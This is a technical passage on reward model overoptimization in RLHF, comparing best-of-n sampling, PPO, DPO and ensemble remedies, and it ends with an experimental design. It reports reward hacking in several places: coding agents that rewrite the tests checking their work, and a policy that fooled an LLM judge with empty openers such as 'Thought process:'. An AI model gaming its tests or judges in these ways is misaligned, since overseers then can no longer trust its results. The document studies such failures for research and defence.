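Gao and colleagues applied these categories to their reward models. They interpreted the $\alpha$ term in their formulas as the effect of regressional errors, which make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy. They attributed the $\beta$ term, which eventually pulls the gold reward down, mostly to extremal errors. An extremal error could occur if longer answers were always better in the training data but stopped being better beyond some length. A causal error would occur if informative answers tended to be long and the reward model learned to reward the length itself. They expected causal errors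 to look much like regressional errors in their experiments.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) describes its models as too weak to produce adversarial errors, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. But the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

Suppose a developer splits training into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that this raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. This gain depends on $\beta$ but not on $\alpha$, so fresh comparisons repair extremal errors but not regressional ones.

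### When noise can lower quality

A short calculation by Gao and colleagues shows why they looked beyond regressional errors. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both $X$ and $Z$ follow normal distributions. The average gold reward among responses with proxy reward $\hat x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

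If both have a mean of zero and the same variance, the fraction is a half. Responses with a proxy reward of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and responses with a proxy reward of 6 have an average of 3. The proxy reward overestimates the gold reward by a growing amount, but the gold reward never falls. In the experiments it did fall, so either the noise was less simple than assumed here or something other than noise was involved.

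Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a more general version for best-of-n sampling. Average quality never falls as $n$ grows if the noise is independent of quality and the logarithm of the noise's density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution.

Both results depend on independence. Suppose half of all responses are good and half are bad. The good ones get scores averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad ones get scores averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is normal and averages zero for both kinds, and the reward model ranks a good response above a bad one 67% of the time. Yet most of the highest scores go to bad responses:

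| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the response is good | 69% | 67% | 45% | 14% | 1.5% |

The top score among 64 draws is usually around 4, so best-of-64 would do much worse than picking a response at random. Gui and colleagues prove that noise of this kind eventually drives best-of-n sampling towards whichever quality level has the noisiest scores. They simulated six settings in which worse responses had noisier scores. Quality clearly declined in four of them as $n$ grew to 512, and in the worst case it ended lower than under random selection. One of the failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

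A falling gold reward is therefore weak evidence that the policy has reached unfamiliar text, because noisier scores for bad responses can produce the same curve even when the responses are ordinary.

How far the gold reward falls is more informative. For any given amount of noise, a better response scores higher than a worse one. So if the noise is independent of quality, an optimizer that favors higher-scoring responses can't favor worse ones on average, however the noise is distributed. Best-of-n sampling and the ideal solution to PPO's objective both favor higher-scoring responses in this way. If the gold reward ends up below that of the reference policy, the errors must depend on quality, or the training must have gone wrong. One example is the PPO policy that Fu and colleagues trained on raw scores, which had a win rate of only 0.1% against its starting model.

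### An error that best-of-n sampling almost never meets

Suppose a reward model badly overrates a certain group of responses, and the reference policy writes one of them once in a million samples. The chance that best-of-n sampling has at least one among its candidates is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$. A trained policy could shift a share $a$ of its responses into the group at a cost of roughly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx a\log\frac{a}{10^{-6}} + (1-a)\log(1-a)$$

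| Optimizer | Share of responses from the overrated group | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | At most 0.006% | 3.2 nats |
| Best-of-12,500 | At most 1.2% | 8.4 nats |
| Trained policy, partly moved | 10% | 1.1 nats |
| Trained policy, wholly moved | 100% | 13.8 nats |

In a test on 1,000 prompts, best-of-64 would probably never sample a response that exploits the error. Best-of-12,500 would sample one on about 12 prompts. Even if these responses were ten points worse than the alternatives, they would lower the average gold reward by only about 0.12 points. Best-of-n sampling would therefore appear unaffected by the error whether or not a remedy had fixed it.

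Matching the two optimizers by KL would not solve the problem. The partly moved policy gives an overrated response at least 1,500 times as often as best-of-64 does, even though its KL is lower.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if average quality at each rank is the same for two reward models except in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking, the average quality of their best-of-n responses can differ by at most the full range of quality multiplied by $1-(1-\delta)^n$. This bound is small until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. A test on a pool of 512 candidates per prompt therefore can't show for certain what would happen with more.

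PPO does not automatically find such an error, because it learns only from responses it samples. If it drew 100,000 responses from an unchanged policy, it would have about a 10% chance of sampling even one from the overrated group. It is more likely to reach that group gradually, if similar but more common responses also earn a little extra reward.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most overoptimization. In their mathematical model, a reward model that misorders the best responses can look fine at low KL but do badly at high KL. If it ranks the best responses correctly, misjudging most of the others does little harm. They tested this with GRPO, using grading rubrics written by a language model as the reward. On medical prompts, refining each rubric with a pair of good responses led to a 22.4% win rate,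 while using a pair of excellent ones led to 26.5%.

But misranking excellent responses can't explain the worst failures. If a reward model exactly reverses the order of the best 10% of responses, extreme optimization produces responses at the 90th percentile of quality, still far above average. For a policy to become worse than its starting point, the reward model must score some bad responses near the top.

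### How independent errors can look shared

An ensemble can make a common error rare. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 1% of responses, and their errors are independent. With just one of these models, best-of-64 finds an overrated response for 47% of prompts. With worst-case scoring, a response is overrated only if all five models overrate it, which happens for one response in ten billion. Even best-of-12,500 would find such a response for only about one prompt in 800,000.

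Such responses still exist, and a policy could move 10% of its output to them with a KL divergence of about 2 nats. If PPO did this, all five ensemble members would score those responses highly. A researcher looking at the scores would see a shared error, even though the members' errors were uncorrelated.

The scoring rule affects how easily PPO could find responses that all five ensemble members overrate. With mean scoring, each additional member that overrates a response raises the reward, so the policy can exploit the members' errors one at a time. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of the five scores, so overrating by only four members doesn't raise the reward. This may help explain why cautious scoring made more difference under PPO than under best-of-n sampling in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and why the members' scores diverged further as PPO optimized the mean.

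Other evidence suggests that PPO exploits both kinds of error at once. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the same summaries at intervals during training. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the two models had different pretraining seeds. The policy was evidently finding responses that some reward models scored highly and others didn't, even as it learned habits that all of them rewarded. The researchers suggest that all the models rewarded these habits because, although ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

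### What each kind of error predicts

The table shows whether the gold reward should eventually fall if only one kind of error is present. Its entries apply when the error is large enough to change which response ranks first and the ensemble uses worst-case scoring. "Rare" means too rare for any practical $n$. For DPO, the reward model or ensemble labels the preference pairs.

| Kind of error | Best-of-n, one reward model | Best-of-n, ensemble | PPO, one reward model | PPO, ensemble | DPO |
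|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, member-specific | Falls | No fall | Falls | No fall | One model's labels teach the error, the ensemble's don't |
| Common, shared | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Both sets of labels teach the error |
| Rare, member-specific | No fall | No fall | Falls if training reaches it | No fall | Little effect, because few pairs contain it |
| Rare, shared | No fall | No fall | Falls if training reaches it | Falls if training reaches it | Little effect, because few pairs contain it |
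| Responses the preference data leave unconstrained | No fall if the reference policy rarely writes them | No fall if the reference policy rarely writes them | Falls if the reward model overrates them | Falls if every member overrates them | Can fall with either set of labels |

In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments, individual reward models failed under both best-of-n and PPO, while the cautious ensembles failed only under PPO without a KL penalty. No single row matches these results, and at least two kinds of error would be needed to produce them. The ensembles could have removed frequent errors specific to individual members, which would explain the best-of-n results, and left rare shared errors that PPO exploited. Members could share those rare errors by coincidence, as in the cases above, so the results don't show that the members' errors were correlated.

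Eisenstein and colleagues saw no decline under best-of-n sampling, even with single reward models. The exploited errors could therefore be rare ones, or common ones that need more than 64 draws to do visible damage. Their PPO policies overproduced lists, which suggests a common, shared error, because the reference data already contained many lists.

In Nguyen and colleagues' DPO experiments, reliable labels did not prevent the decline, which fits the last row. If an ensemble prevents a decline under best-of-n sampling but its labels don't prevent one under DPO, the ensemble's members may have no relevant errors.

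### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Rare errors are especially dangerous if some of them are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can't be relied on to stop reward hacking when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any target average reward and any limit on KL, some policy reaches the target within the limit, yet its responses may be no better than the reference policy's.

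The proof constructs a policy that behaves normally most of the time and occasionally gives a response with a huge score. Suppose a score above $t$ has probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. Two such policies compare as follows:

| Scores that the policy seeks | Probability under the reference policy | Probability after training | Rise in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 nats |
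| Above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.002 nats |

The more extreme policy gains as much reward as the other with about a fiftieth of the KL divergence. If the scores had the same standard deviation but were normally distributed, raising their average by 1.5 would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5 nats.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the result is the opposite. If quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best policy under a KL penalty rises without limit as the penalty weakens. With heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep increasing both reward and KL than to find their extreme policies. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed target, because a policy could then keep increasing its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme.

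Under best-of-n sampling, heavy tails have a milder effect. Gui and colleagues analyze independent errors when quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, quality approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off above the reference policy's average. With heavy-tailed errors, quality rises at first and then falls back to that average, because extreme scores eventually reflect only extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's.

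This decline may start too late to see. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality was clearly declining by $n = 512$ when errors came from thick-tailed Student's t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Passing the reward through a sigmoid would protect KL-penalized training from heavy-tailed errors, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail and so rules out the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct. It would leave best-of-n sampling unchanged, because a sigmoid preserves the ranking of responses.

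*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested limits on the reward for each token in guided decoding, which uses a reward to adjust the choice of each token as the model writes. At high reward strength and without a limit, the average reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the baseline fell below 40%. A tight enough limit prevented this. At low strength, there was no reward hacking even without a limit.

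If limiting the reward works, that doesn't prove the errors were heavy-tailed, because a limit also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty and makes PPO's critic easier to train. Limits can also cause harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if a developer clipped its profits.

### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

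Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Pythia's scores were roughly normal, and so were Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

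Random samples reveal little about extremely rare responses, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average response, and its probability was around $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would use 13.4 nats of KL to raise the average reward by about 0.02 points. With almost the same KL, the policy in the one-in-a-million example could produce only overrated responses. A single bizarre string is therefore much less of a threat than a broad group of responses that is unlikely but far more probable than that string.

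These measurements make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for overoptimization in the two models, but they don't rule them out. The measurements cover the total score rather than the error, and a stronger search might have found higher scores. Kwa and colleagues think the declines Gao and colleagues observed probably came from errors that depend on quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than open ones.

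The newer measurements by Gui and colleagues support the idea that dependence matters more. They used a public collection of answers to five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt and automatic checks of correctness, and tested 13 reward models on each task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was not less accurate than the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With three of the reward models, selecting from more programs made the results worse right from the start:

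| Reward model | Change in correct programs from $n = 1$ to $n = 32$ |
|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | −17.1 points |
| Starling, 7 billion parameters | −16.5 points |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | −7.6 points |

Independent noise of any shape could not cause this, because selecting by score would then do at least as well as choosing at random. The reward models must have systematically overrated incorrect programs. These errors were also common, since they appeared with at most 32 candidates. Starling is on the list even though its scores on ordinary text had looked close to normal.

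The shape of the score distribution is a poor guide to the errors behind it. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a smaller $n$ would help, and rated each predictor on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The spread of the top scores got 0.36, the measured accuracy of top-scoring answers got 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy got 0.97. This raises a doubt about *Best-of-Tails*, which estimates the tail from the scores for each prompt and selects more cautiously when the tail looks heavy. However, Gui and colleagues measured the tail differently and did not test that method directly.

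### Other explanations for a divergence

Even if an ensemble clearly helps under one optimizer and not the other, the cause may lie outside the reward models. The simplest alternative explanation is that the optimizers applied unequal pressure, since PPO moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n sampling did in most of the published comparisons. A single kind of error shared by the ensemble members could explain the whole difference if best-of-n sampling stopped before the error did much damage. Quan's ensembles suggest that this can happen, because they began to fail only at large $n$.

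PPO can also fail because of poor tuning or an unstable critic, which may be why raw scores did more harm under PPO than under GRPO in Fu and colleagues' experiments. An ensemble can't fix an unstable critic, so such a failure doesn't show whether the ensemble's members share errors.

Exploitation can look like instability. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and KL rose sharply. The policy had learned to write openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and then stop. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that compared answers with a reference solution, kept marking these empty answers as correct.

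The error was common across judges. On one set of questions, the Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 73% and GPT-4o 29%. Majority voting did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues then trained new judges with 20,000 additional examples of openers labeled as wrong, and these judges almost never accepted such answers.

If the proxy reward stays high while the responses become useless, the policy is usually exploiting the reward model, but if the proxy reward collapses along with quality, the training has probably broken down.

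The input format can create what looks like a reward model error. Gui and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose among 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When they gave it both the question and the answer, they found no clear decline in accuracy. When they gave it only the answer, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and then fell by 6 percentage points. The clear decline disappeared when they kept the normal conversation format and masked the question, so the altered format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the failure.

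An evaluator that shares the reward model's errors can also distort the comparison by hiding part of a decline, as Eisenstein and colleagues found when they added PaLM 2 as a second judge. It is less likely to show a decline that didn't happen, because it tends to overrate the same responses as the reward model. A measured decline is therefore fairly credible, but an apparent cure is not. If the evaluator misses the failures that best-of-n sampling causes but detects PPO's more extreme ones, the remedy will seem to work only under best-of-n.

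Label noise can also change the outcome. It causes many member-specific errors, which an ensemble can remove, so the remedy may work only on noisy data. But overoptimization can happen without label noise. Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels, and the gold reward still fell under both optimizers.

### Patterns that still identify an error

A decline in quality under best-of-n sampling is the most informative result. The method involves no training, so optimizer instability can't explain the decline. Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve of quality against $n$ can't have more turning points than the curve of quality against rank. If quality rises and then falls as $n$ grows, it must also fall somewhere in the ranking. The errors responsible must be common enough to turn up in samples of the sizes tested. This conclusion still depends on a trustworthy evaluator and the correct input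 format, which is why the code results, which were checked automatically, are more convincing than results scored by another reward model.

If a single reward model shows such a decline and an ensemble doesn't, with the same candidates and range of $n$, a difference in the amount of search can't explain the result. The ensemble must have ranked lower some bad responses that the single model overrated. Coste and colleagues' noisy-label results fit this pattern under best-of-n sampling. Since the gold model also judged the results, the errors that the ensembles removed may have come largely from the flipped labels.

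A failure under PPO alone is much harder to interpret. If every member scores the final responses highly but an independent check finds them bad, the members share an error on those responses. The check can be as simple as counting how often a habit appears in the responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with lists and Hahm and colleagues did with a keyword. These counts show what PPO exploited without relying on a reward model to judge the result. To find out whether best-of-n sampling exploits the same error, a researcher has to count the habit in its responses too.

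## Designing a test that separates the optimizer from the remedy

A fair test runs every optimizer on the same reward models, with and without the remedy, and changes nothing else. It should include PPO, even though PPO takes the most compute, because results from best-of-n sampling may not hold for PPO.

### Can best-of-n results predict PPO results?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. As $n$ grew, they tracked the proxy reward of the selected answer and its gold reward, which was either a stronger reward model's score or simply whether the answer was correct. They then fitted a smooth curve to each and measured the gap between them:

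$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f(d)-g(d)|\,dd}{\int f(d)\,dd}$$

where $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ is the proxy curve and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. A reward model with $\gamma = 0$ predicts true quality exactly. In PPO experiments with up to ten reward models per policy, $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in the trained policies' accuracy ($r^2 > 0.7$).

That is encouraging, but with only ten reward models, an $r^2$ of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. Also, $\gamma$ can be large while the gold reward is still rising, so it doesn't show whether quality declined.

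In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a less reliable link. Their benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the right response, usually from four candidates. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance under best-of-16 sampling. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter policy that averaged 54.1 on their tests. The two score columns below average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

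| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama Instruct instead of Tulu | 3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.85. Without the three deliberately bad ones it is −0.54, and among the nine in the first row it is close to zero. Best-of-n sampling can therefore identify a bad reward model with little compute, but in this experiment it could not identify the best of the decent ones. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so their scores also leave out any decline after that checkpoint.

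Ordinary accuracy tests have similar limits. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

The evaluation design that tracked $\gamma$ most closely had an $r^2$ of 0.74 for predicting PPO results, lower than the 0.83 of another design. Kim and colleagues suggest the mismatch arises because best-of-n sampling benefits from precise ranking, while PPO needs a stable learning signal.

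All these studies compare reward models. None of them tests whether a remedy's improvement under best-of-n sampling predicts its improvement under PPO, so a researcher who wants to know has to run both.

### Fix everything except the optimizer and the remedy

The reference policy, prompts, reward models and judge should be the same in every run. If the policy changes along with the optimizer, as it did in the longest best-of-n tests of WARM, any difference in the results could be due to the policy.

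The reward models should also suit the policy. In the table above, the Llama-based reward models did best under best-of-16 sampling, but one of them raised the PPO score by only 0.4 points over the starting policy. Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same pretrained model, so different fine-tuning was enough to cause this mismatch. A researcher who used an ensemble of such reward models might conclude that ensembles fail under PPO. The warning sign is that the untreated reward model also does well under best-of-n sampling but barely improves the policy under PPO.

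The problem may not always occur, since the pretrain ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested improved PPO even though their members did not share the policy's pretraining. A test can avoid the question by training the reward models from the policy's starting checkpoint, on similar prompts.

### Find where the untreated reward model fails

Before testing a remedy, a researcher should increase $n$ until the untreated reward model is clearly overoptimized. Otherwise, every curve rises and there is no overoptimization for the remedy to reduce.

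One large pool of responses is enough to draw the whole curve. Suppose the pool has $N$ responses to a prompt, sorted from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, with gold rewards $g_1,\dots,g_N$. The average gold reward of best-of-$n$, over every possible choice of $n$ responses from the pool, is

$$\hat R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_i$$

because response $i$ wins only if the other $n-1$ choices all rank below it. Take the four responses from the first section, whose faulty scores put their qualities in the order 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8. For $n = 2$ the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which gives an average quality of 0.57. Gao and colleagues used an unbiased estimator of this kind because it is less noisy than repeatedly drawing new samples. When $n$ is close to $N$, the estimate relies on very few responses per prompt, so the pool should be several times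 larger than the largest $n$ of interest.

If no practical $n$ produces a decline, the researcher can weaken the reward model by making it smaller, training it on fewer comparisons or deliberately flipping some labels. But a reward model can be too weak to be useful. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

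The policy can also be too strong for the test. Malik and colleagues tried several better policies and found that so many of these policies' 16 responses were correct that choosing among them revealed little about the reward model.

### Tune every combination equally

Each combination of optimizer and remedy should get the same number of tuning attempts. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the best KL penalty separately for each method. With noisy labels, the best penalty was 0.1 for mean scoring and 0.01 for the others, so a single shared penalty would have put at least one method at a disadvantage. If the ranking of the remedies changes with the penalty, the comparison probably reflects how well each remedy was tuned.

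Good tuning can hide overoptimization, because the best penalty is often one that stops the policy before quality falls. Each combination of optimizer and remedy therefore needs one run at its best setting, to show how much the remedy helps in practice, and another with a weak penalty, to show whether quality eventually declines. For best-of-n sampling, these settings are the best $n$ and the largest $n$. The researcher should choose settings on one group of prompts and report results on another, since the best of several noisy results will look better than it really is.

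### Use an independent judge and more than one scale

The judge should share neither pretraining nor preference data with the reward models. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models tended to favor text from their own base model or its relatives. A judge from the same family may have the same bias. If a remedy's advantage disappears when a second, unrelated judge scores the same responses, the advantage may have reflected only the first judge's biases. Automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, are better still where possible.

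The researcher should compare results at equal KL and again at equal gain in proxy reward, using one extra untreated reward model to measure that gain. If a remedy looks better on one scale and worse on the other, the conclusion depends on how the researcher measures optimization pressure.

### Repeat with new reward models

Each repetition should use newly trained reward models as well as a new PPO seed. Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO results over three PPO seeds but reused the same reward models, so the repetitions don't show how much the results depend on the particular ensemble. A result obtained with only one ensemble may disappear when someone else trains another of the same kind.

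Three repetitions are a practical minimum, but they are weak evidence by themselves. If a remedy makes no difference, all three will still show an effect in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the size of the effect matters as well as its direction.

The most important number is how much the remedy's benefit differs between optimizers. Suppose an ensemble raises the win rate by 6 points under best-of-n sampling and by 2 points under PPO, an apparent difference of 4 points. That difference is calculated from four win rates, measured with and without the ensemble under each optimizer. If each comes from 1,000 separate prompts and is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, not counting variation between seeds. Using the same prompts in all four conditions usually reduces the error. If the prompts were separate, a margin of about 3 points would take 4,000 prompts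 per condition.

### Rescore the responses with unused reward models

When PPO fails despite an ensemble of five reward models, their scores alone can't show whether they share an error or PPO found rare responses that all five happen to overrate. Scoring those responses with a sixth reward model that wasn't used in training can distinguish the two cases. If each model overrates 1% of responses independently, the sixth would overrate only about 1% of the responses that the other five overrate. If the error comes from something all six learned, the sixth will overrate nearly all of them.

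Ranks put the reward models on a common scale. For each response from the PPO policy, the researcher can calculate the share of the reference policy's responses that each reward model scores lower. Suppose the ensemble ranks PPO's responses above 99% of the reference responses, but the independent judge ranks them above only 30%. If reward models that weren't used in training rank PPO's responses above 95%, they share the ensemble's error. If those models rank the responses above only 35%, PPO mostly exploited the particular reward models in the ensemble.

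The unused reward models should include some with the same pretraining as the ensemble and some with different pretraining. An error that appears only in the first group probably comes from the shared pretraining, and a pretrain ensemble might remove it. An error in both groups may come from the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier test, which used one reward model to drive PPO and another, trained on separate comparisons, to measure the result. Because both models had the same pretraining data, the test may have understated reward hacking.

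### Apply best-of-n sampling to a partly trained policy

PPO may fail because it reaches responses that the reference policy almost never generates, or because something goes wrong in training. A researcher can separate these explanations by saving a PPO checkpoint from before the decline and applying best-of-n sampling to its responses. If the reference policy produces an overrated response once in a million samples and the checkpoint produces it once in a thousand, best-of-64 will have one among its candidates for 6% of prompts instead of 0.006%.

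A fair comparison has to count the optimization the checkpoint has already undergone. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-$n$ sampling from a policy that already behaves like best-of-$n$ is equivalent to best-of-$n^2$. By the same reasoning, best-of-64 from a policy that behaves like best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the reference policy.

The checkpoint's win rate against the reference policy on the training score gives its approximate position on this scale. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) note in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that the best of $n$ responses from the reference policy outscores one new response from it $n/(n+1)$ of the time. If the checkpoint's response gets a higher training score than the reference policy's 94% of the time, the checkpoint is selecting about as hard as best-of-16.

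The researcher can then compare best-of-64 from the checkpoint with best-of-1,024 from the reference policy. If the judge rates the checkpoint's selected responses much lower, PPO has probably moved to a region where the reward models are less reliable. If the two sets of responses are equally good but further PPO training makes the policy worse, the researcher should look for a training problem, such as an unstable critic. The match is only approximate, because PPO can reach the same win rate with a different mix of responses.

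### Train a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling

A policy trained to imitate best-of-n sampling uses the ranking of responses, as best-of-n does, but learns through weight updates, as under PPO.

When ties are rare, best-of-n sampling multiplies a response's probability by about $nF(y)^{n-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than $y$. Sessa and colleagues show that the same distribution maximizes PPO's objective when the reward is $\log F(y)$ and the penalty $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. The researcher can therefore keep the same training algorithm and replace each score with $\log F(y)$.

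This greatly limits the effect of an inflated score. A response at the 99th percentile has a reward of −0.01, and no response can have more than zero. With $n = 100$, the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference policy is only 2.7 times as high for the highest-scoring response as for one at the 99th percentile. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, a ten-point lead would multiply that ratio by 22,000.

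Amini and colleagues trained such a policy with PPO. Before training, they estimated $F$ from about 200 reference responses per prompt, so a larger $n$ required no extra responses. On summaries with $n = 100$, the imitating policy came closer to real best-of-n sampling than the other trained policies did. It clearly beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures, where output is less random, but the two were similar at high temperatures. In their film-review experiments, fine-tuning a model on the winning responses gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL, so it would be a bad substitute in this test.

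The estimate of $F$ limits how large an $n$ the policy can imitate, because a response that beats all 200 samples gets the same estimated rank whether it belongs to the top 0.4% or the top 0.001%. Sessa and colleagues avoid a large $n$ by imitating best-of-2 repeatedly, each time starting from the improved policy. Fourteen rounds would be equivalent to best-of-16,384. But this also moves the starting point, as PPO does, so a researcher isolating the effect of weight updates should keep the original reference policy.

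The researcher also has to check that the imitation succeeded before interpreting the result. A policy imitating best-of-100 should beat the reference policy 99% of the time on the training score. If it wins only 80% of the time, it is as strong as best-of-4, and the researcher should compare it with that instead. If the judge then scores it as highly as real best-of-n sampling, changing the weights did no harm by itself. If the judge scores it much lower, the policy may have learned a habit that worked on some prompts and applied it to all of them.

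Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes a policy harder to exploit, but their main comparisons use the training reward, which can't reveal exploitation. Their results therefore don't show that imitation prevents reward hacking, but their method can be used to test whether it does.

### A plan with numbers

Consider a test of two remedies, a worst-case ensemble of five reward models and a single model that averages the weights of the same five. The control is one of the five, chosen at random in advance. The optimizers are best-of-n sampling, PPO and DPO, with each reward score labeling the same response pairs for DPO. Three remedy conditions, three optimizers and three seeds make 27 basic combinations. Tuning, weak-penalty runs and imitation add to the training:

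| Part of the test | Calculation | Policies to train |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on a separate pilot seed | 3 conditions × 2 trained optimizers × 4 settings | 24 |
| Runs at the best setting | 3 conditions × 2 trained optimizers × 3 seeds | 18 |
| Runs with a weak penalty | 3 conditions × 2 trained optimizers × 3 seeds | 18 |
| Best-of-n sampling | 9 curves from one pool of responses | 0 |
| Imitation of best-of-n | 3 conditions × 3 seeds | 9 |
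| Total | | 69 |

The pilot and the three main seeds need 20 reward models. Reward models from one seed can rescore the policies from another, so the test needs only a couple of extra reward models with different pretraining.

Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs. At that rate, the 30 PPO runs and nine imitation runs would take about 30,000 GPU hours, while training 22 reward models of the same size for one pass through the data would take about 1,400. Smaller models would need less compute without removing any controls.

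The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as a decline, such as a fall of at least 5 points from the peak win rate in all three seeds. The table shows how to read the main results if the control declines under best-of-n sampling and the ensemble does not.

| Further result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The ensemble also prevents a decline under PPO with a weak penalty | The remedy works under both optimizers, within the range tested |
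| PPO with the ensemble declines, and unused reward models still score its responses highly | PPO exploited a shared error |
| PPO with the ensemble declines, and unused reward models score its responses poorly | PPO exploited these particular members, so different or additional members may help |
| Best-of-64 from the PPO checkpoint does much worse than equally strong selection from the reference policy | PPO reached responses on which the reward models are less reliable |
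| Imitated best-of-n does as well as real best-of-n, but PPO declines | Weight updates alone are not the cause, which leaves PPO's use of score gaps or its greater reach |
| DPO declines even when an independent check finds the ensemble's labels accurate | The DPO loss probably left too much unconstrained outside the pairs |

The same readings apply to the weight-averaged model.
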